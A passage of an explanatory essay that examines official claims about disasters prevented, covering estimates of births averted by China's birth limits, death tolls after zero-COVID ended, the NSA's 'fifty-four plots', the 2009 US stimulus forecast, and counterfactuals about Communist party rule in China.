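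Vietnam introduced its own two-child policy in the late 1980s, so comparing China with Vietnam shows what China's limits did beyond what milder limits would have done. Vietnam was missing from the critics' list of 16 partly because the World Bank at the time put its 1970 crude birth rate at 40.6, above the critics' cut-off of 38. The United Nations later revised the rate to 36.5.

Demographers have drawn opposite conclusions from comparing China with Taiwan. In *Would China's Population Be Even Smaller Had There Been No One-Child Policy?* (2019), John Weeks notes how closely China's fertility has tracked Taiwan's, and doubts that the policy did much. Weeks matches the two by calendar year, while Goodkind matches them by income and sees a large effect. In 2001 both had fertility rates of about 1.5, but Taiwan was nine times as rich. The comparison therefore depends on what is held equal as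 well as on which country is used.

Comparing places within China avoids some of these problems. In *China's Below-Replacement Fertility*, Cai (2010) argued that government policy was not the main reason for low fertility in Jiangsu and Zhejiang, two of the most developed provinces, or for its variation from place to place within them. Goodkind objects that such studies rarely measure how harshly local officials enforced the rules. Critics of the policy also pointed to Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province that kept a two-child limit and still had low fertility. Goodkind replies that Yicheng's birth rate was already low before the 1970s and that its officials were coercive too. Wang and colleagues distrust the birth figures behind that reply because the figures show no trace of the famine.

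The timing of the fertility decline gives Goodkind some support. In 1991 the central government made local officials' careers depend on meeting birth targets, and many provinces raised fines to two or three times average annual pay. Fertility fell from 2.2 in 1990 to 1.6 in 2000 and then barely changed, although incomes kept rising rapidly. But the economy also grew rapidly in the 1990s, and migration and schooling increased. Susan Greenhalgh, an anthropologist who has studied the policy's origins, told Hvistendahl that the effects of the policy and of social change can't be separated because each influenced the other.

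### A China made of other countries

Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, tried to avoid choosing the comparator themselves. They used the synthetic control method, in which a computer builds a comparator by blending several countries. Gietel-Basten had earlier co-written the critics' reply to Goodkind.

The researcher first picks features that should resemble China's, in this case fertility, income, schooling, life expectancy, mothers' average age at birth and the ratio of boys to girls among small children. The computer then looks for a set of weights, none negative and all adding up to 1, that brings the blend as close as possible to China in the years before the policy. After the policy starts, the weights stay fixed. If F<sub>j,t</sub> is country j's fertility in year t and w<sub>j</sub> is its weight, then

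effect in year t = F<sub>China,t</sub> − Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub> F<sub>j,t</sub>

For instance, if the blend were half India, at 5.0 children per woman, and half Thailand, at 4.0, its fertility would be 4.5. If China's fertility were 3.0, the estimated effect of the policy would be −1.5 children per woman. The method assumes that a blend that resembled China before the policy would have continued to resemble it without the policy.

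To judge whether China's gap is larger than chance would produce, the team calculated gaps for other countries as if they had adopted the policy too. China's gap counts as significant if it lies outside the range that covers 95% of the other countries' gaps.

For the limits that became official in 1973, the blend was 37% India, 21% Jordan, 15% Thailand and 10% Ireland, plus small shares of many other countries. China's fertility fell well below the blend's, and the team estimates that China had 85 million fewer people by the end of the 1970s as a result, with a 90% confidence interval of 60 to 94 million. For the one-child policy, the team used a new blend, 75% South Korea, that matched China between 1973 and 1979. The gap between China and this blend was not significant. The blended China had 70 million fewer people in 2015 than the real one, as if the one-child policy had increased the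 population.

Gietel-Basten and colleagues call this outcome puzzling and suggest that China's fertility statistics may be wrong. The choice of South Korea explains at least part of it. China's fertility was falling sharply between 1973 and 1979 because of the earlier campaign, so the computer selected countries where it was also falling fast. South Korea fitted because it was developing very rapidly, and its fertility later became the lowest in the world. The blend was also much richer than China, with an income per head about 2.7 times China's in those years (converted from the team's logarithmic averages).

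In his formal comment, Goodkind objects that the method still relies on human choices, now about which features to match. He also notes that requiring complete data removed 123 countries from the analysis, and that these averaged about one more child per woman than the countries that remained. Gietel-Basten and colleagues reran the analysis with looser data requirements, which let in 103 countries for the 1973 limits and 123 for the one-child policy, and reached the same conclusions. But when they used only countries that earlier researchers had considered similar to China, even the effect of the 1973 limits was no longer statistically significant, although the test was weak with so few countries.

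Goodkind's most telling point comes from keeping the weights for the blend of India, Jordan and Thailand fixed after 1979, as the method allows. He then reads from the team's own graph that birth limits since the 1970s have left China with at least 700 million fewer people. The same method and data can therefore give a huge effect or none, depending on which years set the weights. Weights from before 1973 show what might have happened without any limits, while those from 1973 to 1979 show what might have happened if the earlier limits had stayed.

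### What the estimates disagree about

| Estimate | Comparator | Period | What it counts | Millions fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission study | China's own trend, 1950–70 | 1970–1998 | births, all limits | 338 |
| Official claim, 2006 | not stated | 1970–2005 | births, all limits | 400 |
| Official claim, 2009 | not stated | from 1980 | births, one-child policy | 400 |
| Goodkind | Vietnam | 1970–2015 | population, all limits | 360 |
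| Goodkind | 16 countries | 1970–2015 | population, all limits | 520 |
| Goodkind | India | 1970–2015 | population, all limits | 940 |
| Goodkind | 16 countries | 1980–2015 | population, one-child policy | 400 |
| Wang and colleagues, rerunning Goodkind | 16 countries, various rebounds | 1980–2015 | population, one-child policy | 173 to 379 |
| Wang and colleagues, rerunning Goodkind | Vietnam, various rebounds | 1980–2015 | population, one-child policy | 130 to 263 |
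| Gietel-Basten and colleagues | blend led by India | 1973–1979 | population, 1973 limits | 85 |
| Gietel-Basten and colleagues | blend led by South Korea | 1979–2015 | population, one-child policy | none significant (70 more) |
| Goodkind, extending Gietel-Basten | blend led by India | 1973–2019 | population, all limits | at least 700 |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from definitions. The figure of 520 million covers all limits up to 2015, while the figure of 85 million covers six years of the earlier campaign, so both could be right. "The effect of the one-child policy" also depends on what the policy is compared with. Wang and colleagues say the proper alternative is a China that kept the limits of the 1970s. Goodkind's subtraction uses a China whose fertility returned to the level of countries without any limits. Better data could not settle which comparison to use, but each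 side could say which one it means.

Other disagreements are about facts, and evidence can at least narrow them. They include how far fertility would have rebounded in 1980, how many births parents hid from the census, and how much fines deterred people. Goodkind cites research which found that parents in areas with double the usual fines had 0.3 to 0.4 fewer children. With the 16 countries as the comparator, raising the assumed rebound from 3.0 to 4.6 more than doubles the one-child policy's effect, whereas switching the comparator to Vietnam reduces the effect by only about a quarter.

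Estimates of the births prevented by all of China's birth limits depend most on the comparison used. The earlier estimates that Goodkind lists show this because they all cover roughly the same period, 1970 to 1990. One researcher assumed that fertility would have stayed at its 1970 level and got 400 million. In 1992, Goodkind himself got 155 million using Vietnam as the comparison and 110 million using Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan.

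A careful forecaster would reject the official method even if they agreed with its result. Crude birth rates in the 16 countries fell by an average of 14 per 1,000 between 1970 and 1998 without mandatory limits. Projecting a slow decline from the earlier birth rates of such countries would lead to the false conclusion that many of them had prevented millions of births through such limits.

The forecaster could still give a reasonable range of 100 to 500 million fewer people by 2015 for all birth limits since 1970. The low end assumes that Gietel-Basten and colleagues are right that the one-child policy made no difference. The 85 million people missing by 1979 would still have had children, and at the growth rate in Goodkind's projection, they and their descendants would have numbered about 140 million by 2015. Starting from the bottom of the confidence interval gives about 100 million. The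 high end is below 520 million because that figure is probably too high, given that China developed faster than the 16 countries. For the one-child policy alone, the range is from almost nothing to about 300 million, and the top of that range requires fertility to have rebounded immediately to 4.0.

The official figure of 400 million could thus be about right for all birth control since 1970, but it is probably too high for the one-child policy alone. Evidence constrains estimates of that policy's share much less than it constrains the broader claim that birth limits greatly reduced China's population, even though births are easy to count and dozens of countries have had similar declines in births. Anyone estimating what a whole political system prevented lacks both of these advantages.

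### After the limit ended

The end of the one-child policy tested a related official belief, that the limit was holding back a wave of births. As late as 2007 the family planning commission warned that fertility was at high risk of rebounding, and the authorities predicted a baby boom when they relaxed the rules. Caixin Global's *Two Cheers for Population Decline* (2019) reports that births rose from 16.55 million in 2015 to 17.86 million in 2016, the first year in which all couples could have two children, but had fallen to 15.23 million by 2018. Wang and Cai (2019), in *China isn't having enough babies*, put the fall in 2018 alone at more than 11%. Even pessimists had expected more births. A demographer writing in Sixth Tone's *China's Demographic Crisis Is a Reality* and a co-author had long warned of low fertility, yet they forecast that births would peak in 2017, a year later than they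 did.

This is strong evidence against the official belief, but it does little to settle how many births the policy had prevented. Gietel-Basten and colleagues say the weak response makes sense if development had already lowered the number of children people wanted. Goodkind also expected no boom, but he argues that two decades of harsh enforcement after 1991 had "reprogrammed" parents to want small families, so that by 2015 the limit was no longer needed to keep births down. Surveys can't easily distinguish these explanations, because parents who say they can't afford a second child may not know where their idea of a normal family came from.

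South Korea's fertility fell to 0.92 children per woman by 2019 without any birth quota, so development can evidently make fertility very low by itself. Goodkind also assumes in his projections that every comparison country will reach 1.5 by 2060. Both sides therefore think Chinese families would eventually have become very small without the policy, and they disagree about how many more children would have been born before then.

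## What happens when a claim about a prevented disaster does meet evidence?

The end of the one-child limit revealed little about how many births it had prevented, but there is clearer evidence about other claims of prevented harm. Sometimes a government ends the policy and people can see what follows, as with China's zero-COVID policy. In other cases investigators get access to the records, as they did with American surveillance after 2001. Officials may also have published a baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the policy, which people can compare with later events. They did this for the American stimulus of 2009.

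### China ends zero-COVID

For almost three years, China kept infections near zero with mass testing, quarantines and city-wide lockdowns. *Xi: Dynamic zero-COVID policy works* (Cao, 2022) reports that Xi Jinping, visiting Wuhan in June 2022, said the policy was correct and must be "unswervingly upheld". He also said that a "herd immunity" approach would have unimaginable consequences in a country with so many people. The South China Morning Post's *China to press on with ‘zero Covid’, despite economic risks* reports that Xi said the policy could continue until "the final victory".

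Xi gave no number, but epidemiologists had just published one. Cai, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron in China*, fitted a model to the early growth of that spring's outbreak in Shanghai. They simulated what would happen if 20 infected people entered the country on 1 March 2022 and the government imposed no strict controls. Over six months, the simulated epidemic caused 112 million symptomatic cases and about 1.55 million deaths. At the peak, patients would have needed a million intensive care beds, and China had 64,000.

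On 7 December 2022, after protests in several cities, the government dropped nearly all its controls. Official household surveillance suggests that about 90% of the population caught the virus within five weeks. The condition in Cai and colleagues' forecast had now been met, and with Omicron, the variant they had modelled.

China's disease control agency confirmed only about 81,000 hospital deaths between 9 December and 30 January. But Du, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023*, note that China closed its national testing system that December and twice changed its criteria for a COVID death. Their estimate of 1.41 million deaths is close to the forecast of 1.55 million, but the two figures are not independent. Du and colleagues took the number of infections from the surveillance data, but took vaccination rates and vaccine effectiveness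 from the paper by Cai and colleagues, and death rates from another modelling study.

Studies of actual deaths provide a better test. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, counted the obituaries that three universities publish for all their current and retired staff. At the two in Beijing, deaths in December were five times the expected number. They used internet searches for words such as "crematorium" to extend this result to other provinces, and estimated 1.87 million excess deaths (deaths beyond the number normally expected), with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 4.43 million. Jha, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Excess deaths in China during SARS-CoV-2 viral waves in 2022–2023*, asked 8,004 adults about deaths in their families and found that death rates among people over 60 had roughly doubled, which implies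 about 1.35 million excess deaths. The most reliable data are local. In one district of Shanghai, officials registered 20,990 deaths between 7 December and 23 February, when about 7,650 would have been normal.

The Shanghai figures come from *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID policy* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a review that found four national estimates of excess deaths, ranging from 0.71 to 1.87 million. These estimates also depend on a number no one can observe, how many people would have died anyway. Fung and colleagues attribute the lowest estimate to its high figure for expected deaths, 2.2 million compared with 1.3 or 1.35 million in two other studies. But the study with the lowest estimate covered three months, while the other two covered two months. Its expected deaths per month were at most about an eighth higher, so most of the disagreement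 must be about how many people actually died.

All these methods have weaknesses. University pensioners are older than most people, for example, and a survey that captures 456 deaths has a large margin of error. Fung and colleagues also mention a projection of only 153,000 to 249,000 COVID deaths, which applied South Korean and Hong Kong fatality rates to China. Still, even the lowest of the four national estimates is nearly nine times the official count. Xi was right that letting the virus spread would kill a great many people.

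The official count of about 81,000 deaths from the reopening is hard to reconcile with this warning. Cai and colleagues put China's excess deaths from influenza at about 88,000 a year. If the official count were right, zero-COVID would have prevented only roughly as many deaths in 2022 as flu causes in an ordinary year. The government's claim about what its policy prevented is therefore credible only if its own death count is far too low.

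### What the wave did not settle

The wave confirmed that the threat was real, but it did not show that the government was right to keep the policy until December 2022 or to end it as it did. In the model that produced the 1.55 million figure, about 77% of the simulated deaths were among the unvaccinated, who made up 12% of the population. Some 52 million people aged 60 or over were not fully vaccinated in March 2022, and vaccinating them cut the simulated deaths by 61%. Giving the most effective antiviral drug to everyone with symptoms cut them by 89%. No single measure brought deaths down to the level of a flu season, but some combinations did.

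There was also evidence from real outbreaks. Du and colleagues compare the worst 52 days of the Omicron waves in Hong Kong and Australia. In Hong Kong, where only 49% of people over 60 had two vaccine doses before March 2022, 1,166 people per million died. In Australia, where 90% had them, 137 per million died. The two places also used different vaccine mixes, so vaccination rates may not explain the whole gap. Still, Chinese officials had nine months to act on this warning.

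China did little to prepare for the end of zero-COVID. *Elite Death Notices Expose the Hidden Toll of China's Zero-COVID Exit*, a brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarises a study of death notices for 10,705 prominent people over 65, which estimates the national toll at 1.44 to 2.56 million. The brief also says that hospitals lacked antivirals and intensive care beds, and that booster protection was past its peak when the controls ended. Many of the deaths that bear out Xi's warning were therefore probably avoidable. In June, Xi had compared zero-COVID only with doing nothing. The important alternative by then was a prepared reopening, but none took place, so its death toll could not be observed.

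The death toll of the reopening also doesn't show how many lives zero-COVID saved over three years. Estimating that requires a comparison covering the whole pandemic. By June 2023, the United States had reported 3,332 deaths per million people and Japan 603. Du and colleagues put China's true figure at about 1,014. At the American rate, about 3.3 million more people would have died in China, and at the Japanese rate about 600,000 fewer, though Japan's reported count probably misses some deaths too. Japan never ordered its residents to stay at home, but it is much richer than China. The comparison with India in SCCEI's brief favours China more, since India's cumulative toll was 42% to 162% higher. Zero-COVID very probably saved lives compared with an uncontrolled epidemic in 2020, before there were vaccines, but it is much less clear whether it did better than a moderately strict policy followed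 by mass vaccination.

### How the official story survived

State media changed their account of the virus within a few weeks. In November 2022, Xinhua, the state news agency, cited health experts and data on Omicron's death rate to justify the controls. In December, it cited experts who compared Omicron with seasonal flu. In February 2023, its report *China achieves major, decisive victory in COVID response* (2023) announced the leadership's verdict that China had created "a miracle in human history". It said that practice had proved the leaders right in their judgment of the pandemic, their major decisions and their "major strategy adjustments". By this account, the leaders were right both to keep the policy and to abandon it, and they could have said the same if they had reopened in 2021 or 2024.

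The comparison behind the claim had also changed. In June, the claim compared China with what would have happened if the virus had spread through the country. After the virus did spread, Xinhua compared China with other countries, saying its COVID fatality rate was still the lowest in the world. CNN (2023) notes that leaders had cited this statistic throughout the pandemic. While infections were rare, the rate reflected the controls, but after the reopening it depended on how officials counted deaths. China's reported rate was 85 per million, and the estimate by Du and colleagues is about twelve times higher.

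The State Council Information Office's *Covid-19 Prevention, Control and Origins Tracing* (2025) says that national unity enabled China to "withstand multiple waves of outbreaks and emerge victorious". It devotes one of its three chapters to American mismanagement of the pandemic. A comparison with the United States favors China more than a comparison with Japan would.

Chinese citizens could notice the reversal, and some evidence suggests that it reduced the government's credibility. Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Twisted tongue*, surveyed 3,314 people in China in December 2022. Four groups read real excerpts from Xinhua reports, and a control group read about astronomy. Some people read only a December report in favour of reopening, while others first read a November report defending zero-COVID. The excerpts contained either arguments based on expert opinion or commands and slogans.

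None of the four treatments improved people's rating of the government's COVID response. The only statistically significant effect on that rating was among those who read both sets of expert arguments, who rated the response 0.16 points lower on a seven-point scale than the control group did, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. The reports in favour of reopening did increase people's stated preference for reopening, by 0.17 to 0.25 points. Yang and Zhu suggest that readers may have already held this view and felt safer expressing it once it was official.

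The loss was small, and the control group's average rating was still 5.13 out of 7. People who read both sets of slogans even became less willing to join a protest against a local lockdown, perhaps because such a blunt reversal reminded them of the government's power. The experiment measured reactions once, in the month when both messages were fresh. People had fewer reminders later, as Chinese media barely mentioned COVID once the wave had subsided, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' review of 2023.

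### Fifty-four plots

A surveillance programme can stop a terrorist plot only by contributing to a particular investigation. Investigators keep files, so someone with access to them can check what the programme contributed and what agents already knew.

In June 2013, the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about two National Security Agency (NSA) programmes. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the NSA collected nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies. These records list numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, it collected emails and other messages of foreigners abroad. The NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that month that the programmes had prevented more than 50 terrorist plots since 2001, according to *NSA Chief: Surveillance Stopped More Than 50 Terror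 Plots* (2013).

The number soon became more precise. Alexander (2013), in *Remarks by GEN Keith Alexander*, told a conference that the agency had given Congress a list of 54 cases in which the programmes "contributed to our understanding" and often helped to disrupt plots. He said 42 were plots and 12 involved material support for terrorism. Thirteen of the 54 had a link to the United States, and telephone records had contributed to 12 of these. A few minutes later, he said: "We have defended the nation 54 times". His breakdown doesn't support that claim, because most of the cases were abroad and 12 were not plots.

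In October 2013, Senator Patrick Leahy questioned Alexander about the number. According to a transcript on the blog emptywheel, Leahy objected that the cases "weren't all plots, and they weren't all thwarted". Alexander agreed that they were not all plots and that only 13 had any American connection. Leahy also cited earlier testimony by Alexander's deputy that the outcome depended on the bulk telephone records in only one case. The Washington Times (2013) reported that Alexander said the telephone database had foiled one or perhaps two plots.

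In one of these cases, Basaaly Moalin, a cab driver in San Diego, had sent $8,500 to al-Shabaab, a Somali group affiliated with al-Qaeda. The case did not involve an attack, but the think tank New America describes it as the only plot the government used to justify the programme's importance. After examining many terrorism cases, New America concluded that the telephone records had no discernible effect on preventing acts of terrorism. However, its researchers had to work largely without classified files. Hot Air's *NSA phone-record collection had "no discernible impact" on counterterrorism* (2014), a post on a conservative blog, points out that they could not tell what had started 27.6% of the investigations.

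The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent, bipartisan agency with five members appointed by the president, had access to classified files. Its chairman told Congress that the Board had received classified briefings from the NSA, the FBI and the CIA, and had sent the intelligence agencies a draft of its factual account of the programme's effectiveness so that they could correct it (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). In its January 2014 report, the Board said that it had not found "a single instance" of a threat to the United States in which the telephone programme "made a concrete difference" to the outcome of an investigation (quoted in beSpacific, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report on NSA Massive Metadata surveillance*). Two of the five members disagreed with parts of the analysis and with two of the twelve recommendations.

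This is about as close as anyone gets to refuting a claim about prevented attacks. The Board still had to judge what would have happened without the programme, but the question was narrow and did not require imagining how a whole country would have developed differently. If the FBI already knew of a suspect, or could have obtained the same call records with an ordinary court order, the database probably made no difference.

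The finding applies only to the telephone programme. Section 702 data played a part in 53 of the 54 cases, and Landau and Lubin (2020) call that programme pivotal in tracking and preventing plots, while the value of the telephone records had declined. In Alexander's main example, the NSA was reading the emails of an al-Qaeda member in Pakistan when it came across Najibullah Zazi, who was planning an attack in New York in 2009. Agents consulted the telephone database only after the FBI had identified him. By presenting a joint total, officials gave the telephone programme part of the credit for what the Section 702 programme had achieved.

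Defenders of the telephone programme then changed what counted as success. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, accepted that the programme had not been essential to preventing attacks but said it was still important, and argued that one success would justify it. The files can't refute this, because it is partly a claim about future attacks and partly a judgment about how much privacy to give up for a small chance of stopping one. Officials sometimes also offer a long period without attacks as proof of success, and the files can't refute that either. But the NSA had applied a stricter standard to a similar programme for email records. Alexander said in his June speech that the agency had closed it in 2011 because it wasn't useful enough in practice. Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records in 2015.

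### The unemployment chart

In January 2009, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, two economists advising Barack Obama, published "The Job Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Plan". A chart in the paper showed unemployment peaking at about 8% in 2009 with a stimulus of slightly more than $775 billion, and at about 9% in 2010 without one. Governments rarely publish a forecast of what would happen without their policy. Congress passed a $787 billion stimulus in February, and unemployment reached 10% in October.

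Unemployment with the stimulus turned out higher than Romer and Bernstein had forecast without it, so the president's opponents reprinted the forecast chart for years with the actual figures added. Some concluded that the stimulus had failed or made things worse.

The forecast was certainly wrong. But it combined a baseline with an effect:

unemployment with the stimulus = baseline − reduction due to the stimulus

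Romer and Bernstein forecast that unemployment in the last quarter of 2010 would be 8.8% without the stimulus and that the stimulus would lower it by 1.8 points, to 7.0%. The actual rate was about 9.5%. That single figure cannot show whether the baseline, the estimated reduction or both were wrong.

| | Baseline | Change due to the stimulus | Unemployment, end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast in January 2009 | 8.8% | −1.8 points | 7.0% |
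| If the forecast effect was right | 11.3% | −1.8 points | 9.5% |
| If the stimulus did nothing | 9.5% | none | 9.5% |
| If the forecast baseline was right | 8.8% | +0.7 points | 9.5% |

The last three rows fit the outcome equally well. To conclude that the stimulus raised unemployment, the critics had to trust the forecasters' baseline while rejecting the rest of the forecast.

There is good evidence that the baseline was too low. Unemployment was already 8.3% in February 2009, the month the stimulus became law, and it reached 9.0% in April. The government had spent little of the money by then, so the stimulus had hardly begun to work, and these figures are an almost direct test of the baseline. The economy had also been shrinking much faster than anyone knew at the time. The government first estimated that output fell at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008, but statisticians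 later revised this to more than 8%.

In July 2009, Vice President Joe Biden said that the administration had misread how bad the economy was. This changed the baseline after the fact, which a government whose policy had failed would also want to do. Here the change was justified, because the unemployment figures and revised output data supported it regardless of what people believed about the stimulus. Romer and Bernstein had also warned in a footnote that some private forecasters expected unemployment to reach 11% without a stimulus. The footnote shows that the higher baseline wasn't invented later, though a range on the chart would have been much better.

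A worse baseline explains why the forecast failed, but it doesn't show that the stimulus worked. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the economy, estimated that the stimulus lowered unemployment by between 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points at the end of 2010. Romer and Bernstein's 1.8 points falls near the top of this range. But the office mostly multiplied the money spent by the effects that earlier research had found for similar spending, so its estimate would have been much the same even if the stimulus had done nothing.

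Other economists tested whether states that received more federal money gained more jobs, as they should have if the money creates jobs. A simple comparison would mislead, because states in deeper trouble often got more help. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and three co-authors, in "Does State Fiscal Relief During Recessions Increase Employment?" (2012), therefore looked at money that states received through Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The formula for allocating it gave more to states that had spent more on Medicaid before the recession, regardless of how their economies were doing. Chodorow-Reich and his colleagues found that an extra $1 million produced about 38 job-years (a job-year is one person employed for one year). Daniel Wilson, in "Fiscal Spending Jobs Multipliers" (2012), used several such formulas and found a smaller effect, about eight jobs per million dollars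 after a year.

In a 2011 working paper, Timothy Conley and Bill Dupor estimated that the stimulus saved about 450,000 government jobs but reduced private employment by about a million jobs, though the private-sector estimate was very uncertain. Chodorow-Reich reviewed the research in 2019 and concluded that a dollar of spending in a state raised that state's output by about $1.80.

Comparing states with one another during the same recession avoids the disputed national baseline. But it leaves out anything that affects all states alike, such as the expectation of higher federal taxes or a change in interest rates, so economists need theory to estimate the national effect from the state results. Chodorow-Reich argues that because interest rates were already near zero in 2009, the national effect was probably about as large as the state effect or larger. Economists who expect households to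 save more in anticipation of future taxes would put it lower. The evidence makes it likely that the stimulus reduced unemployment, but it doesn't confirm the 1.8-point reduction that Romer and Bernstein forecast.

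## Would China or Russia have fallen into chaos without its ruling party?

The American stimulus and the telephone programme each changed one thing in a country that otherwise stayed much the same. A ruling party shapes the courts, the army, the schools, the economy and the country's alliances, so anyone who imagines China without it has to imagine all of these being different too. Evidence can still help answer the question, but which evidence is relevant depends on when the party is supposed to have disappeared and what replaced it.

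### Removed when, and replaced by what?

"Without the Communist Party, China would have fallen into chaos" could be about a China in which the Communists lost the civil war in the late 1940s, leaving the Kuomintang to govern a very poor country after more than a decade of almost constant war. It could also be about a China in which the party gave way to the protesters in Beijing in 1989. The party would probably have stayed in office, perhaps sharing power, in a country ten years into market reforms. Or the claim could be a warning about what would happen if the party collapsed tomorrow, in a middle-income country with no legal opposition ready to take over.

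The best evidence about what would have followed a Communist defeat in China's civil war is how the rest of Asia developed after 1945. If the party had given way to the protests of 1989, a useful comparison is other governments that gave way to mass protests at about that time. The best guide to a collapse tomorrow is what has followed the fall of other autocracies. Someone can consistently believe that a collapse tomorrow would be bloody and that China would have done better under another government since 1949.

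Russia's Communist Party lost power in 1991, so people have seen one version of what happens without it, which they haven't in China. Many Russian what-if claims are about Stalin instead. Many people died building the canal that supplies most of Moscow's water. A Russian engineer quoted in a Moscow Times column (2010) had no love for Stalin but thought "there was no other way to do it". The columnist calls this view typical of both officials and ordinary Russians.

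"Chaos" needs a definition too. It could mean civil war, the break-up of the country, the collapse of central authority or a steep fall in living standards. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, recorded how autocratic regimes have fallen since 1946 and sorted the events by number of deaths, with more than 1,000 as the top category. Any definition must also apply to what actually happened. The famine that followed the party's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people by most estimates, and armed factions fought each other in Chinese cities during the Cultural Revolution. In Russia, Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison estimate that income per person in 1921 was 63% below its 1913 level, after a world war, the revolution that brought the Communists to power and a civil war. Defenders of either party therefore have to argue that it prevented something worse than the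 chaos that occurred under it.

### Rules for judging a historical what-if

Tetlock and Belkin (2020), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, a collection first published in 1996, proposed six criteria for telling plausible what-ifs from implausible ones:

1. The speaker states clearly what changes and what follows from it.
2. The steps in the argument are consistent with each other and with the change.
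3. The change rewrites as little known history as possible.
4. The argument agrees with well-established theory.
5. It also agrees with well-established statistical patterns.
6. The principles behind it have other consequences, which people can check in the real world.

Hu Xijin's essay breaks the rule about consistency in at least one place, where it suggests that a China without the party might have had American troops on its soil, as South Korea does. But American troops are in South Korea because of a war in which Communist China fought on the other side. Without a Communist China, that war might have gone differently or never started, and the United States would have had less reason to keep an army in the region.

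It is also hard to remove the Communists from China's history without changing much else. If they had lost a few battles in 1948, the Kuomintang would have governed a ruined country that still contained a large Communist army. If Japan had not invaded in 1937, the Kuomintang would have had a much better start, but the Second World War in Asia would also have been different. Both are versions of "no Communist victory", but chaos is more likely in the first.

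The last criterion is the most useful for official claims. The 2019 white paper's statement that China would have tended towards disintegration seems to rest on the idea that a very large and varied country needs firm, unified leadership. If that were generally true, India should have broken up. Its partition in 1947 killed hundreds of thousands of people or more, but the country has since held together through several insurgencies and many changes of government.

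### China without a Communist victory

In the Global Times essay, Hu rejects Taiwan as a comparison, arguing that it is too small, that pressure from the mainland gave its rulers a strong sense of crisis, and that its economy soared with the full support of the United States. Hu prefers to compare China with Southeast Asia, South Asia and the Korean Peninsula, which together have roughly 2.5 billion people. Hu also argues that the Kuomintang had its chance to govern the mainland, but never fully controlled the warlords, failed to solve the land ownership problem and lost half the country to Japan.

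The objection that Taiwan is too small to compare with China is reasonable, since it has about as many people as Beijing and no distant provinces to hold. The Kuomintang also arrived with much of China's gold and many of its most experienced officials, and it inherited railways and schools from Japanese colonial rule. Its defeat may also have made it a better government. In the early 1950s it carried out land reform in Taiwan, where it did not depend on landlords for support as it often had on the mainland.

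But Taiwan is an especially useful comparison because the party that would have ruled China did rule there. Hu bases his low opinion of the Kuomintang on its record during years of invasion and civil war, when almost any government would have struggled. In Taiwan the party killed thousands of people while suppressing an uprising in 1947, and then governed under martial law for 38 years. It also oversaw one of the fastest rises in income in history, and later gave up its monopoly on power without a civil war.

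In Hu's mix of countries, India and Indonesia had large, poor and mostly rural populations, as China did. But they differed from China in language, religion, colonial history and schooling, and neither had a counterpart to the Kuomintang. The table shows how much the choice of comparator matters. It uses Angus Maddison's historical estimates of income per person, in 1990 dollars adjusted for differences in prices. By these estimates, China's income rose 15-fold, from about $450 in 1950 to $6,700 in 2008. The third column shows what China's income would have been in 2008 if it had grown from $450 as fast as the comparator's.

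| Comparator | Growth in income, 1950–2008 | China's income in 2008 at that rate | Actual income relative to this |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 4.8-fold | $2,200 | 3.1 times as high |
| Indonesia | 5.5-fold | $2,500 | 2.7 times as high |
| Thailand | 11-fold | $4,800 | 1.4 times as high |
| South Korea | 23-fold | $10,300 | about a third lower |
| Taiwan | 23-fold | $10,200 | about a third lower |

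Party rule tripled China's income if India is the comparator, but reduced it by about a third if the comparator is Taiwan. Hu's mix favours the party because most of the people in it live in India and Southeast Asia, though the choice isn't absurd. The party's record also varied over time. In 1978, after almost three decades of its rule, China was about as poor as India, with income a little under $1,000 per person. Nearly all of China's lead over India came after the party turned to markets and foreign trade, as South Korea and Taiwan had done earlier.

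The comparison should also include death rates, not just income. Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen pointed out in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India avoided a famine like China's of 1959–61 but lost more people over the years because its ordinary death rate was much higher. By that measure, party rule saved lives on balance compared with India. But Taiwan and South Korea had neither a great famine nor India's high death rate.

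Holland's definition of an effect assumes that one unit's outcome doesn't depend on another unit's treatment. The Communist victory in China violates this assumption for most of Asia, and choosing better comparison countries can't fix that. The United States gave Taiwan and South Korea so much help largely because the Communists had won in China. If the Kuomintang had won, Taiwan would have been one of China's provinces, and the Taiwan that people now compare with China would not have existed.

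### The crackdown of 1989

At a security forum in Singapore in June 2019, China's defence minister, General Wei Fenghe, defended the army's killing of protesters in Beijing thirty years earlier. He called it "a correct policy" and said that because of it "China has enjoyed stability and development", which he thought the thirty years had proven (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019). The number of deaths is still unknown. Hong Kong Free Press puts it at hundreds or possibly more than 1,000, while DW's *China says Tiananmen crackdown was 'correct'* mentions a secret British cable that put it at up to 10,000.

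The record of those thirty years cannot by itself prove anything about the crackdown, because it covers only what actually happened. The timing of China's economic growth also fits Wei's claim about development badly. The economy had already grown by an average of nearly 10% a year in the decade before 1989. Growth then fell to about 4% in 1989 and 1990, as opponents of market reform gained influence, and recovered strongly only after Deng Xiaoping revived the reforms in 1992. South Korea and Taiwan both kept growing fast after they democratised, which counts against the possible reply that China's later reforms needed a party firmly in control.

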